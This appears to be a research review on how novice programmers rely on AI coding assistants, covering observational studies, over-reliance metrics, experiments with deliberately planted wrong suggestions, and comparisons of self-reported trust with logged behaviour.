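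Kazemitabaar and colleagues list another sign that is easy to miss in an acceptance rate. In 135 requests, learners asked for code similar to what was already in their editor. One asked Codex to "ask for another number" when the program already had a line that did nearly the same thing. The learner could have reused that line but may not have understood it well enough to do so.

Learners also showed signs of active learning. In 30 cases they temporarily changed generated code to see what would happen, and in 26 they used it as an example for writing or fixing their own. One child, P2, had forgotten the colon and indentation in a loop, so P2 asked Codex to "say hello 10 times" and used the result to correct the loop by hand. A measure that only records whether generated code ended up in the program would miss this use of Codex.

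Sørli and Aalberg (2025), in *How and Why Novice Students Use LLM-Based Tools*, reused this codebook for 16 observed sessions with first-year students in Norway. They added a fifth approach because in nine of the 27 tasks, students asked AI to explain a concept or the assignment and then wrote all the code themselves. Codex had been set up only to generate code, whereas most of the Norwegian students used ChatGPT, which also answers questions. A codebook made for one kind of assistant may therefore need new categories for another.

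### Newer think-aloud studies

Hak and colleagues observed 14 introductory students at the University of Southern California over video calls. The students shared their screens, thought aloud and could use any resource. They had five minutes to find the largest of several numbers, ten to write a countdown timer and 30 to create a game. The timer required a delay function that the researchers didn't expect the students to know.

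Students spent about 10% of their time with AI on the first task and nearly 40% on the timer. Eleven of the 14 asked for a full solution at least once. The researchers counted pasting in the whole assignment as asking for one, even without an instruction to solve it.

Many students read the answers closely. Eight spent an average of almost four minutes each working out what generated code did. But students rarely adapted the code much or went on to solve a similar problem themselves. Hak and colleagues call this "pseudo-apprenticeship", because the students watch an expert's work without moving on to the guided practice an apprentice would get. This may still be over-reliance by the learning definition, but the researchers didn't test learning, so they can't say how much the reading helped.

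One student seemed more independent in their requests than in the program they produced. The student told the chatbot to teach them rather than give the answer, but it still gave them complete code. When the student later asked for other game ideas, the chatbot supplied a finished game, and the student used most of it.

Two researchers worked out the segments and labels together, so there is no agreement score. They recruited only students who had recently used AI for assignments, so the 11 requests for full solutions are weak evidence of how common such requests are among beginners generally.

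In *How Do Novice Programmers Solve Code-Tracing Problems When ChatGPT Is Available?*, Adeeb and Muldner (2025) found much more independent work than they had expected from earlier reports of over-reliance. They gave 21 novices a short video lesson on programming basics and had them learn about `for` loops from ChatGPT. The participants then thought aloud while working out what four programs would print, with ChatGPT still available.

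The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A beginner can trace a short loop by hand but can't easily invent a delay function she has never seen. Hak's students also relied on AI much less for the familiar first task. Researchers who want to know whether a student over-relies on AI in general need to observe her on several kinds of task.

*Uncovering Behavioral Patterns in Student-LLM Conversations during Code Refactoring Tasks* (2025) offers further evidence that students use the same tool in very different ways. It covers refactoring, which means improving a program's structure without changing what it does. The two most common patterns were handing the whole job to the AI and only asking questions about code the student had already refactored. Good solutions were associated with asking questions, though better students may have been more likely to work that way.

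### Which findings have held up

The slow accept is the best confirmed of the behaviours that observers first noticed in 2022. It appeared again in the eye-tracking sessions, and 34 of Clover's 55 students did it at least once. Students using chat assistants do something similar. Sørli and Aalberg recorded 14 cases of students using AI code directly, and in ten of them the student typed the code out instead of pasting it.

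Students also backtracked with Clover, but a smaller share did so (19 of 55, compared with 13 of 19 with Copilot). Suggestion length may explain some of this difference. Prather and colleagues noticed that students more often changed or deleted long suggestions, and Clover displays only single lines. The Copilot figure is also imprecise. Even if the 19 students had been a random sample of beginners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 85%.

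To find out how much AI contributes to such behaviour, researchers need to observe students working without AI. Keystroke data from Edwards and colleagues showed that beginners delete a lot of code anyway. In *Efficiency or Understanding?*, researchers randomly assigned 30 novices in the Philippines to work with or without ChatGPT, then analysed screen recordings and observers' notes from both groups. The ChatGPT group completed more of the tasks. With a comparison group like this, researchers could check whether students who get stuck without AI also keep writing, changing and deleting code without making progress.

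Shepherding and drifting are less well established. None of these studies reports how many students did either, or whether two people can reliably tell them apart. Both descriptions also come from observing students who used an assistant that made frequent mistakes. In the logs that Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied, 19% of Codex's answers had some kind of problem. A current assistant would probably write the whole Minesweeper program correctly at the first request, leaving students little opportunity for either behaviour. The patterns may now occur mainly in larger projects, where students still have to combine many pieces of generated code.

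Being watched may have made students look more independent than they usually are. Learners requested a whole solution for 46% of tasks in the logs, but for only 19% in the Norwegian sessions, where an observer sat beside each student. The learners' ages, tools and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Sørli and Aalberg tried to reduce the effect by holding sessions in a classroom where participants often studied and using student assistants as observers, because students were used to having an assistant nearby. But the observers also asked students to explain each use of AI, which students working alone would not have to do.

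## Testing students with deliberately wrong suggestions

Current assistants make few mistakes on beginners' exercises, so researchers who use the outcome definition often have to plant errors, as Hutchison and colleagues did with Clover's attention checks. The researchers then know before the session which suggestions a student should reject. They can also give every student the same errors, which makes students easier to compare.

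### Three scores

Once each suggestion has a known verdict, researchers can calculate three proportions from the four-cell table:

```
over-reliance        = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

under-reliance       = right suggestions rejected / right suggestions shown

appropriate reliance = (right accepted + wrong rejected) / all suggestions shown
```

Suppose a student sees eight right suggestions and six wrong ones, and accepts seven of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 3/6 (50%), her under-reliance is 1/8 (12.5%), and her appropriate reliance is 10/14 (71%). The three scores have different denominators, so they don't add up to 100%.

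Pitts and colleagues used these scores in the largest experiment of this kind with programming students, which involved 432 undergraduates in computing-related courses at the University of Florida. In a single lab session, each student predicted the output of 14 short Python programs, with a chatbot's recommendation and explanation for each. Eight recommendations were right, and the other six contained a planted mistake, either in logic, such as a wrong loop condition, or in syntax, such as a missing parenthesis.

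The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance, so all the students saw the same ones, in random order. GPT-3.5 answered any follow-up questions live, so a student who questioned a wrong recommendation might have received a correction or a further defence of the mistake.

A student counted as accepting a recommendation if her final answer matched it. The averages were:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation |
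|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 86.03% | 25.52 |
| Under-reliance | 2.37% | 8.27 |
| Appropriate reliance | 61.77% | 10.78 |
| Correct final answers | 61.21% | 10.93 |

The average student accepted about five of the six wrong recommendations and nearly all of the right ones. Appropriate reliance follows from the first two rows:

```
right recommendations accepted = 8 × (1 - 0.0237) = 7.81

wrong recommendations rejected = 6 × (1 - 0.8603) = 0.84

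appropriate reliance = (7.81 + 0.84) / 14 = 61.8%
```

The Florida students' average score of 62% is weaker evidence that they relied on the chatbot sensibly than it first appears. A student who agreed with the chatbot every time, without reading a single program, would have scored 8/14, or 57%, less than five percentage points lower. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, people who accept all of an AI's advice are always exactly as accurate as the AI.

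The score also depends on how many errors the researchers plant. If only one of the 14 recommendations had been wrong, and the rates at which students accepted right and wrong advice had stayed the same, their appropriate reliance would have been 92%. So researchers should report the share of wrong advice with the score, and shouldn't compare scores from studies with different shares.

An intervention can raise appropriate reliance just by making people accept more of the AI's advice. In an experiment on used-car prices, Mishra and colleagues found that adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot errors. Reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately would show when this happens.

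The last row of the Florida results suggests that students rejected the chatbot's errors mostly when they could work out the answer themselves. Each program has only one correct output, so appropriate reliance and accuracy can differ only when a student rejects a wrong recommendation and then gives another wrong answer. The gap of 0.56 percentage points between the two measures implies that this happened in roughly one in ten rejections of wrong recommendations.

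### Separating judgement from a habit of accepting

A student can have a high over-reliance score because she can't tell right advice from wrong, or because she accepts nearly everything despite having some idea of which is which. Signal detection theory, originally a way to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI advice in *Beyond AI advice*. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. From these they calculate:

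```
sensitivity (d') = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = -0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))
```

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. A student who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a sensitivity of 0. A negative bias means she tends to accept advice regardless of its quality, and a positive bias means she tends to reject it.

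For the Florida students, the hit rate is 97.63% and the false-alarm rate is 86.03%:

```
d' = 1.98 - 1.08 = 0.90

c  = -0.5 × (1.98 + 1.08) = -1.53
```

A student with the same sensitivity but no bias would accept 67% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong advice, so her over-reliance score would be 33% instead of 86%. The students could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they accepted advice so readily that this ability made little difference to their answers.

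These group averages may not describe many of the individual students. The maximum over-reliance score is 14 points above the average, but the standard deviation is 25.5, so some students must have scored far below the average. Because the conversion to z is not linear, the average of the students' individual sensitivities could differ considerably from 0.90. The standard deviations in the table also imply a correlation of about −0.25 between over-reliance and under-reliance. Students who rejected more of the wrong advice tended to reject a little more of the right advice too, which suggests that some of them were more sceptical in general.

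Calculating sensitivity for each student brings a different problem. Many students probably accepted all eight right recommendations, and z of 100% is infinite. A common remedy adds half a case to each count, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones:

```
corrected rate = (number accepted + 0.5) / (number shown + 1)
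```

With eight right recommendations and six wrong ones, a student who accepts everything now gets a sensitivity of 0.13 instead of 0, only because the two counts differ. Rejecting one wrong recommendation raises her sensitivity to 0.80. Six wrong recommendations are therefore too few to rank individual students, though they are enough to describe a large group. A researcher who wants individual scores needs many more wrong recommendations, or a statistical model that estimates all the students' sensitivities together.

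### Trust, skill and two studies that disagree

After the task, students rated their trust in the chatbot at an average of 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Those who trusted it more tended to have lower appropriate reliance (a correlation of −0.42) and fewer correct answers (−0.38). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 3.7 percentage points less appropriate reliance. Pitts and colleagues also tested whether moderate trust might be best, since too little could lead students to reject good advice. Appropriate reliance fell less steeply at higher levels of trust, but it never began to rise.

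The researchers suggest that students who trusted the chatbot scrutinised it less. However, they measured trust after the task, so some students may instead have rated the chatbot lower because they had caught its mistakes.

An earlier study by the same team, *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), offers some support for this second explanation. In it, 50 students did a task with the same mix of eight right and six wrong recommendations. Over-reliance correlated with students' trust in the chatbot after the task (0.44), but not significantly with their general trust in AI before it. The sample was small, and general trust in AI isn't the same as trust in a particular chatbot. Researchers could learn more by measuring trust in the chatbot at several points during the task. Students also had some idea of how they had behaved, since their ratings of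 their own over-reliance correlated with their measured over-reliance (0.36).

The two studies disagree about which students rely on AI appropriately. These are the correlations with appropriate reliance:

| Survey measure | 2025 (50 students) | 2026 (432 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in programming | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Self-rated programming knowledge | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) | 0.37 | 0.04 |
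| Trust in the chatbot after the task | −0.30 | −0.42 |

The larger study doesn't support the 2025 conclusion by Pitts and colleagues that programming knowledge protects students from accepting flawed advice. With 50 students, a correlation of 0.37 is consistent with a true value from about 0.10 to 0.59. In the larger study, which had 432 students, the true values for the first three rows are probably all between −0.13 and 0.13.

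The 2025 results already gave only weak support for that conclusion. None of the measures that students completed before the task correlated significantly with over-reliance. Knowledge, confidence and need for cognition correlated instead with under-reliance, at −0.44, −0.31 and −0.31. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were less likely to reject good advice, but they were not clearly better at catching bad advice. In the 2026 study, hardly anyone rejected good advice, so this relationship would have been hard to detect.

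Neither study tested programming skill directly. A student who says she understands loops may not be able to trace one, so the near-zero correlations don't show that skill makes no difference. A short programming test, taken before the study and without the chatbot, would measure skill better.

In the 2026 study, appropriate reliance fell more steeply with trust among students who rated themselves higher on AI literacy or need for cognition. These students did better than their classmates at low levels of trust, but their advantage shrank as trust rose. Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective students may stop checking once they trust a system. Another possible explanation is that these students adjusted their trust more when they noticed errors. Both effects were small. For example, adding AI literacy to the model raised the share of variation it explained from about 17% to 19%.

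### When a student makes the same mistake alone

Consider this program, which resembles those in the Florida study:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 5):
    total += i
print(total)
```

Suppose students are asked what a program prints when it adds up the numbers in `range(1, 5)`, and the chatbot has been scripted to say 15. The correct answer is 10, because `range(1, 5)` stops at 4. A beginner who thinks the 5 is included will also answer 15, and she will be counted as over-reliant even if she never looked at the chatbot's suggestion. This is likely to happen often, because the most convincing planted errors tend to be mistakes that beginners make themselves.

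Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that researchers who see only the final answer can't tell whether the person followed the AI or would have given that answer anyway.

One remedy is a control group that gets the same problems without advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) included a no-AI condition in *AI Knows Best?*, a study of how well people judge tutors' praise for students. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 people recruited online decided whether each piece of praise was effective. In each condition they judged 20 examples, and the AI was wrong about four of them. The table shows how often participants were wrong about the examples that the AI got wrong:

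| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI's verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Difference | 14.4 points | 21.9 points |

Participants were wrong about more than half of these examples even without AI, so the AI's verdict accounts for only the difference between their error rates with and without it. Without a control group, a researcher would report over-reliance of 66% and 76%.

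Berger and colleagues go a step further by asking how many people the advice could have misled. If 51.6% of tutors would have been wrong anyway, only the other 48.4% had a right answer to give up:

```
share misled = (wrong with advice - wrong without advice) / right without advice

tutors     = (66.0 - 51.6) / 48.4 = 30%

non-tutors = (75.5 - 53.6) / 46.4 = 47%
```

Berger and colleagues calculate this for each item and average the results, so their method might give slightly different figures. The calculation also has to be adapted for programming. Participants in Chen's study had only two options, so everyone who was wrong agreed with the AI. A program can have many wrong outputs, so a researcher should count only the control answers that match the planted wrong answer. If 30% of students without a chatbot answered 15 and 86% of students with one did, the chatbot would have misled 80%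 of those who would not have answered 15 anyway.

Pitts and colleagues had no such group, so their results can't show how much of the 86% was due to the chatbot. The baseline is probably well below the 52–54% in Chen's study, because a student who misreads a program may reach any of several wrong answers. It could still be substantial for a problem like the one above.

### Recording an answer before the advice

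A control group shows how much a group was misled, but not which students. To find that out, researchers can ask each student for an answer, show the advice, and then let her change her answer. Schemmer and colleagues score only the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
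| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

They combine these into two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), another experiment on AI advice, writes as simple fractions:

```
relative AI reliance   = correct AI reliance
                         / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

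relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance
                         / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)
```

One measure is the share of a student's own mistakes that she fixes when the AI is right. The other is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong. A student who always chooses correctly between her answer and the AI's scores 1 on both.

Suppose a student answers the 14 Florida problems before and after seeing the chatbot's advice. On the eight problems with right advice, she first gets five right and corrects the other three after seeing the advice, so her relative AI reliance is 3/3, or 1. On the six with wrong advice, she first gets two right, then keeps one of those answers and gives up the other, so her relative self-reliance is 1/2, or 0.5. On the remaining four of those six, she makes the same mistake as the chatbot before seeing its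 advice and keeps her answer. Her simple over-reliance score would be 5/6, or 83%, even though wrong advice changed only one of her answers.

The example also shows a weakness of these ratios for beginners. Her relative self-reliance depends on just two problems, and it would be undefined if she had answered none of the six correctly at first. The weakest students therefore provide the least data for this ratio, even though they may be the ones a teacher worries about most.

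The ratios also leave out some cases where the advice influenced the student. A student might first answer 14, then switch to the chatbot's answer of 15. If both answers are wrong, the case counts towards neither ratio. This can't happen when a question has only two possible answers, because only one of them is wrong. For open-ended answers, researchers should report such switches separately.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they respond to advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions don't begin with one. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They found that people who disagreed with right advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Those averages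 give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about +0.6, meaning that people leaned towards rejecting advice.

The Florida students leaned strongly the other way, but the comparison isn't fair. Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the Florida figures also include cases where the student and the chatbot would have agreed anyway. In addition, some of the people in the ten datasets were medical specialists, and in several of the studies they had given their own answers first.

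Pitts and colleagues recommend making students commit to an answer before they see the AI's, to reduce over-reliance. A first-answer design may therefore make students more careful than they would otherwise be. This design works well for studying which students change their minds and when, but a control group is better for estimating how often an assistant that answers first misleads students.

For inline suggestions, a researcher could wait until the student has written her own line, then offer a wrong replacement. This would show whether she replaces a correct `count++;` with `count--;`, but it would no longer resemble ordinary use of the tool. An easier method is to switch suggestions off for a randomly chosen half of the class and record how often those students make the same error themselves.

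### Planting bugs in working code

The Florida students predicted what programs would print, and couldn't accept part of an answer or repair it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted errors in code that students had to get working. They ran the study as a graded take-home lab in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Of the 1,037 students enrolled, 917 took part, and the researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task.

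Students described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. The platform then handled the code as follows:

1. It ran the code against hidden tests.
2. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug. It often arose because the student's request didn't match the task.
3. If the code passed, the platform asked the model to write five versions with a realistic bug in them.
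4. It showed the student the first version that compiled but failed the tests. This was an injected bug.
5. If none of the five qualified, the student received the correct code. This happened in about 7% of exchanges.

One task was to count the negative values in an array. In one common injected bug, `count++;` became `count += 2;`, so the program counted every negative number twice. In another, the line that initialized the counter no longer set it to zero. The platform produced 104 distinct bugs for this task alone. This variety is realistic, but it also means that some students got harder bugs than others, a problem the fixed script in Florida avoided.

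Students could edit the code directly or send the model another request. The researchers compared what students did when the first code they received in a session contained each kind of bug:

| | Injected bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.57% | 45.42% |
| Sent a new request first | 31.46% | 51.71% |
| Succeeded at the next step | 89.92% | 51.16% |
| Median size of edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

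A new request counted as a success if the model's next answer was correct before the platform put another bug in it. Otherwise, students who sent requests could almost never have succeeded.

The results suggest that most students will read and repair code that is nearly right. Students with injected bugs were more likely to change a few characters, while students with natural bugs were more likely to clarify the request. These choices are sensible, since a natural bug often means that the model misunderstood the task. But Pădurean and colleagues caution that the type of bug may not have caused the difference. A student got an injected bug only if her request had already produced correct code, so these students may already have understood the task better. The difference in first actions was also clear for only two of the five tasks. For two others it could have been due to chance, and the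 fifth had too few injected bugs to compare.

The study gives little evidence about whether students would have noticed the bugs themselves. The researchers warned them at the start that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The platform then showed them which tests had failed. A student who saw that the program returned 6 instead of 3 already knew there was a bug and only had to find it. The 67.57% figure therefore measures how students go about repairing code. It can't be used as an over-reliance score by counting everyone who sent a new request as over-reliant, because those students had also recognised that the code was wrong.

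To measure how well students detect bugs with the same platform, a researcher could hide the test results until the student says she is satisfied with the code. The researcher would also need to leave much more of the correct code unchanged, because if nearly every answer contains a bug, a student who rejects every answer without reading it will look like an excellent reviewer.

In a questionnaire after the exercise, about 52% of students agreed that it was easy to find and fix the bugs, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code. Many described the exercise as useful practice in reading and debugging code, but the researchers didn't test whether it improved either skill.

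### How often the assistant should be wrong

Planted errors are far more common than real ones. The chatbot was wrong 43% of the time in the Florida study and 20% in Chen's. At a more realistic rate of 5%, a student would need to do 120 problems to see six errors, which is too many for one session. Researchers can instead show each student only one or two errors and recruit more students. This would give a good estimate for the group but almost no information about each student.

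A high error rate can distort the results in either direction. Students who catch an early mistake may become more careful and over-rely less than they would on a tool that is usually right. But students in a lab lose little by accepting a wrong answer, so they may check less than they would in graded work. Since Pitts and colleagues randomised the order of the problems, their data could show whether students accepted fewer errors as the session went on. Chen and colleagues had the AI answer the first five examples correctly so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it, which probably made them more willing to accept the errors that followed.

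Researchers should report results for syntax errors and logic errors separately. A missing parenthesis would stop a real program from running, so a student would normally find it within seconds, but a wrong loop condition might go unnoticed until someone tried an unusual input. Current assistants seldom make either mistake on a beginner's exercise. They are more likely to solve a slightly different problem from the one the student had in mind, and students who are good at spotting a planted error such as `count--;` may not be good at spotting this kind of mistake.

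Predicting a program's output is also an unusual task, since students can normally just run the program. The Florida study therefore shows how students judge advice by reading it, but it can't show how many would have accepted the same advice and then tested it. Students in the Auckland study could test their code, but the platform did the testing for them. Raees and Papangelis note that scripted advice, used in 7 of the 22 studies they reviewed, lets researchers control what people see, but that people may respond differently to a real system.

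Finally, students need to be able to detect the error. If almost nobody in a control group can solve a problem, accepting wrong advice on it reflects the problem's difficulty more than whether students checked. A researcher could drop such problems or analyse them separately.

### Deception and debriefing

Hutchison and colleagues kept their attention checks secret so that students wouldn't look for them. Pădurean and colleagues warned students about mistakes in general but didn't mark which ones they had planted. A general warning is more honest than secrecy, but the results then describe students who are already on their guard. Researchers could measure the warning's effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the class.

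Any deception needs approval from an ethics board, and it calls for particular caution in a course, because the students came to learn programming and the researchers are giving some of them false explanations of it. In the Florida study, students accepted 86% of the wrong recommendations, each of which came with supporting reasoning. Without a correction, some might go on believing that a loop runs once more than it does. A debriefing should therefore explain the right answer for each wrong suggestion, rather than just announce that some of the advice was false. If several lab groups take part, the debriefing may have to wait until the last group has finished, because students talk to one another.

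Students may also draw the wrong conclusion about AI. One student in the Auckland study, after a reminder that the bugs were deliberate, suggested that chatbots in general give wrong answers to keep people sending requests. Others could start rejecting good advice because they think assistants are wrong nearly half the time. Researchers can prevent this by telling students in a debriefing how often the tool would have been right without the deliberate changes.

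Planted errors also shouldn't lower anyone's marks. Students in Auckland needed to solve only two of the five tasks for credit, and 897 of the 917 did. In a lab where the errors could affect students' marks, researchers could award credit for taking part, or mark the work as if the student had received correct suggestions. Students should also be able to withdraw their data once they learn what the study was about, since they couldn't fully consent to it beforehand.

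## Whether reported trust and reported use match behaviour

Recording and labelling sessions can take months, while a class can fill in a questionnaire in ten minutes. If students' answers matched their behaviour, researchers could skip much of that work. Testing this requires answers and recordings from the same students, and few researchers have collected both.

Questionnaires about AI tools ask about three things that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude to the tool, use is something the student did, and dependence is usually her own sense of how much she needs it. A student may distrust ChatGPT, use it every day and check everything it writes. Each kind of answer would therefore have to predict something different:

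| What she reports | Sample item | What it would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I trust AI tools to give me useful advice for programming." | How readily she accepts suggestions afterwards |
| Use | How many prompts she sent for an assignment, chosen from ranges such as 3–5 or 6–10 | The number of prompts in her chat log |
| Dependence | Whether she relies on AI for programming tasks she might struggle with alone | How much worse she does when the AI is taken away |

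The items on trust and dependence come from *Trust, Usefulness, and Dependency on AI in Programming* (2025), a student survey. The item on use comes from *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026).

Some researchers treat the acceptance rate as a measure of trust, but *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) rejects this. Neither trust nor the acceptance rate can be used to measure the other unless researchers show that the two are correlated.

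### The Virginia study

Gardella and colleagues tested this with 27 novices, 17 at the University of Virginia in 2023 and 10 at Virginia State University in 2024. Each student worked on Python tasks in four 20-minute blocks, two with GitHub Copilot and two without. Each block had up to eight tasks, and a student's program had to pass all the tests for one task before the student saw the next. The two highest scorers at each university earned a bonus.

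Before and after each Copilot block, students answered five questions about trust with ratings from 0 to 10. The researchers adapted the questions from a 1989 scale for people who operate automatic control systems. One question was "How confident are you for Copilot to behave predictably?" and another was about avoiding errors and bugs.

To measure compliance, the researchers counted how often students accepted code with one of Copilot's built-in features, such as the Tab key or a button. Students did this about 19 times per block on average, with a range from 1 to 69. The study produced three main results:

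| Link tested | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before a block and acceptances during it | 1% fewer acceptances per point of trust | 10% fewer to 8% more |
| Acceptances and tasks completed | 2% more tasks per acceptance | 1% to 3% more |
| Tasks completed and trust afterwards | 0.17 points more trust per task | 0.07 to 0.26 points more |

In the study by Gardella and colleagues, students' trust in Copilot beforehand did not predict how many of its suggestions they accepted, but the study was too small to rule out a link. According to the interval in the table, a student who trusted Copilot three points more than a classmate might accept anywhere from 26% fewer suggestions to 27% more. The researchers call the result inconclusive and note that earlier research on automation found a small positive link.

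Inconsistent answers probably don't explain why students' trust scores were a poor guide to their acceptance of suggestions. Trust scores at the end of one Copilot block and the start of the next, with no use of Copilot in between, had a correlation of 0.93, though some students answered twice in quick succession and may have remembered their earlier answers. Acceptance was also fairly stable, with an estimated correlation of 0.83 between a student's two blocks.

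The researchers' main explanation is that accepting a suggestion carried almost no risk. Students could run the tests and undo anything that failed, so even those who distrusted Copilot had reason to try its suggestions. Trust might matter more when students can't easily tell whether the code works.

### Why more acceptances went with more completed tasks

If each accepted suggestion is associated with 2% more completed tasks, ten extra acceptances are associated with about 22% more. Students completed two tasks or fewer in half of all blocks, so for a typical student this increase would be less than half a task.

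Accepting more of Copilot's code was likely to help because the tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short problems that researchers use to test AI models, and Copilot should have been highly reliable on them. The same habit could lower a student's score if the suggestions contained planted errors or the project had no tests, so this result doesn't show that accepting suggestions is good in general.

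The link may also exist partly because working faster led students to accept more suggestions. A student who finished a task moved on to another, where Copilot could offer more code. Fast students therefore had more opportunities to accept suggestions, and Gardella and colleagues counted total acceptances, not the share of suggestions accepted.

The count also leaves out AI code that students typed out or copied by hand. The researchers suggest that accepting code in these ways might depend more on trust because it takes longer.

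Students at Virginia State rated their trust more than a point higher than students at the University of Virginia did, yet accepted 58% fewer suggestions. This is weak evidence of a mismatch between trust and behaviour, because the two groups used different versions of Copilot. The newer version had a chat panel and other ways to accept code, and its users saw updated training videos.

### Trust before and after a task

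When students rate their trust in a tool before a task, they are predicting how useful it will be, but their rating afterwards partly reflects how the task went. In the Virginia study, students' trust stayed level if they completed about three tasks and tended to fall if they completed fewer.

Suppose two students both start with a score of 6 for trust in Copilot. The first completes seven tasks and the second completes none. On the study's estimates, their scores afterwards would be about 6.7 and 5.5. The first student probably also accepted more suggestions. A researcher who measured trust only at the end might conclude that trust had made her accept more, although both students started with the same trust.

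Researchers have to measure trust before a task to predict behaviour, and both before and after it to learn how experience changes trust. If they measure it only afterwards, they can't tell whether the trust or the behaviour came first. This problem also applies to the negative link that Pitts and colleagues found between trust after the task and appropriate reliance.

### Comparing reported use with recordings

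Hak and colleagues surveyed, interviewed and recorded the same 14 students. In interviews, five described AI as a last resort for debugging, after steps such as reading the compiler's error message or asking a classmate. In the recordings, most participants turned to AI immediately after a compilation error. In the survey, 43% said they used debuggers (tools for stepping through a program line by line), but nobody used one during the session.

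Some of this gap may come from the setting. Students were describing their usual coursework, and someone with five or ten minutes for a task may not bother with a debugger. Their accounts also matched some of their behaviour. On the familiar first task, students typically wrote and compiled code before asking AI for help. One of the five who called AI a last resort never sent it a prompt.

Reported habits can partly predict behaviour. In the Hamburg experiment, Rahe and Maalej found that students who said they used generative AI regularly were more likely to ask the chatbot for a full solution. This result is tentative because only 23 students used the chatbot. However, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that in a science task, students' ratings of their own AI skills and awareness of their thinking predicted neither how they managed their use of the AI nor how well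 they did.

Other studies compare survey answers with logs only for a whole group. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), 27 of 92 surveyed students said that AI tools wrote code for them. Keystroke logs showed more pasting than in earlier semesters, when the course banned AI for assignments. The logs don't identify the source of text pasted from outside the editor, so the extra pastes could have come from those 27 students, from others who didn't report having AI write code, or partly from sources other than AI. Researchers could narrow these possibilities by comparing each student's answer with that student's log.

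JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) compares two years of logs from 800 professional developers with a survey of 62. Deletions rose by about 100 a month among AI users and by about 7 among non-users, yet half of the survey's respondents, all AI users, said that their editing hadn't changed. JetBrains concludes that developers often don't notice such changes. However, the survey and the logs weren't matched person by person. AI users' typing also rose, by almost 600 characters a month, so a developer who typed and deleted more might reasonably say that her editing hadn't changed.

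### Memory and embarrassment

Students may misreport their use because they can't remember it. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* warns that heavy users have to choose between close ranges, such as 3–5 and 6–10 prompts, well after finishing an assignment. It recommends checking their answers against server logs.

Research on phones suggests how large such errors can be. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time were within 5% of the logged time. That is a strict standard, since someone who estimates three hours but logs three hours and ten minutes would miss it. Rough estimates may still separate heavy users from light ones.

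Students may also hide their use of AI. In an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, reported by the broadcaster KQED, 60% said they used AI tools, while 90% believed that the average student did. The researchers suspect that shame led some students to conceal their use. But both figures could be accurate, because if 60% of students use AI, the average student arguably uses it. Only logs or other independent evidence could show how many students concealed their use.

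### Dependence and over-reliance scales

People who call themselves dependent on AI may not score as dependent on existing scales. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but those 74 as a group did not score as dependent on existing measures, many of which draw on addiction research. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks.

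In Milton and colleagues' questionnaire, participants who felt more dependent on chatbots also tended to report using them more often, with a correlation of 0.53. Both measures are self-reported, so the correlation doesn't show that either matches behaviour. The researchers collected no logs and didn't test how participants managed without chatbots.

The researchers who develop these scales have rarely checked them against behaviour. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* reviews four earlier instruments and lists behavioural evidence for only one, a reliance scale by Hou and colleagues. That evidence was limited, and the check against chat histories covered only students with high scores, so it can't show whether students with low scores behave differently. The paper's own 20-item scale was tested on 382 students, 14 of whom were also interviewed, but the scores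 were compared mainly with other self-reports rather than with behaviour.

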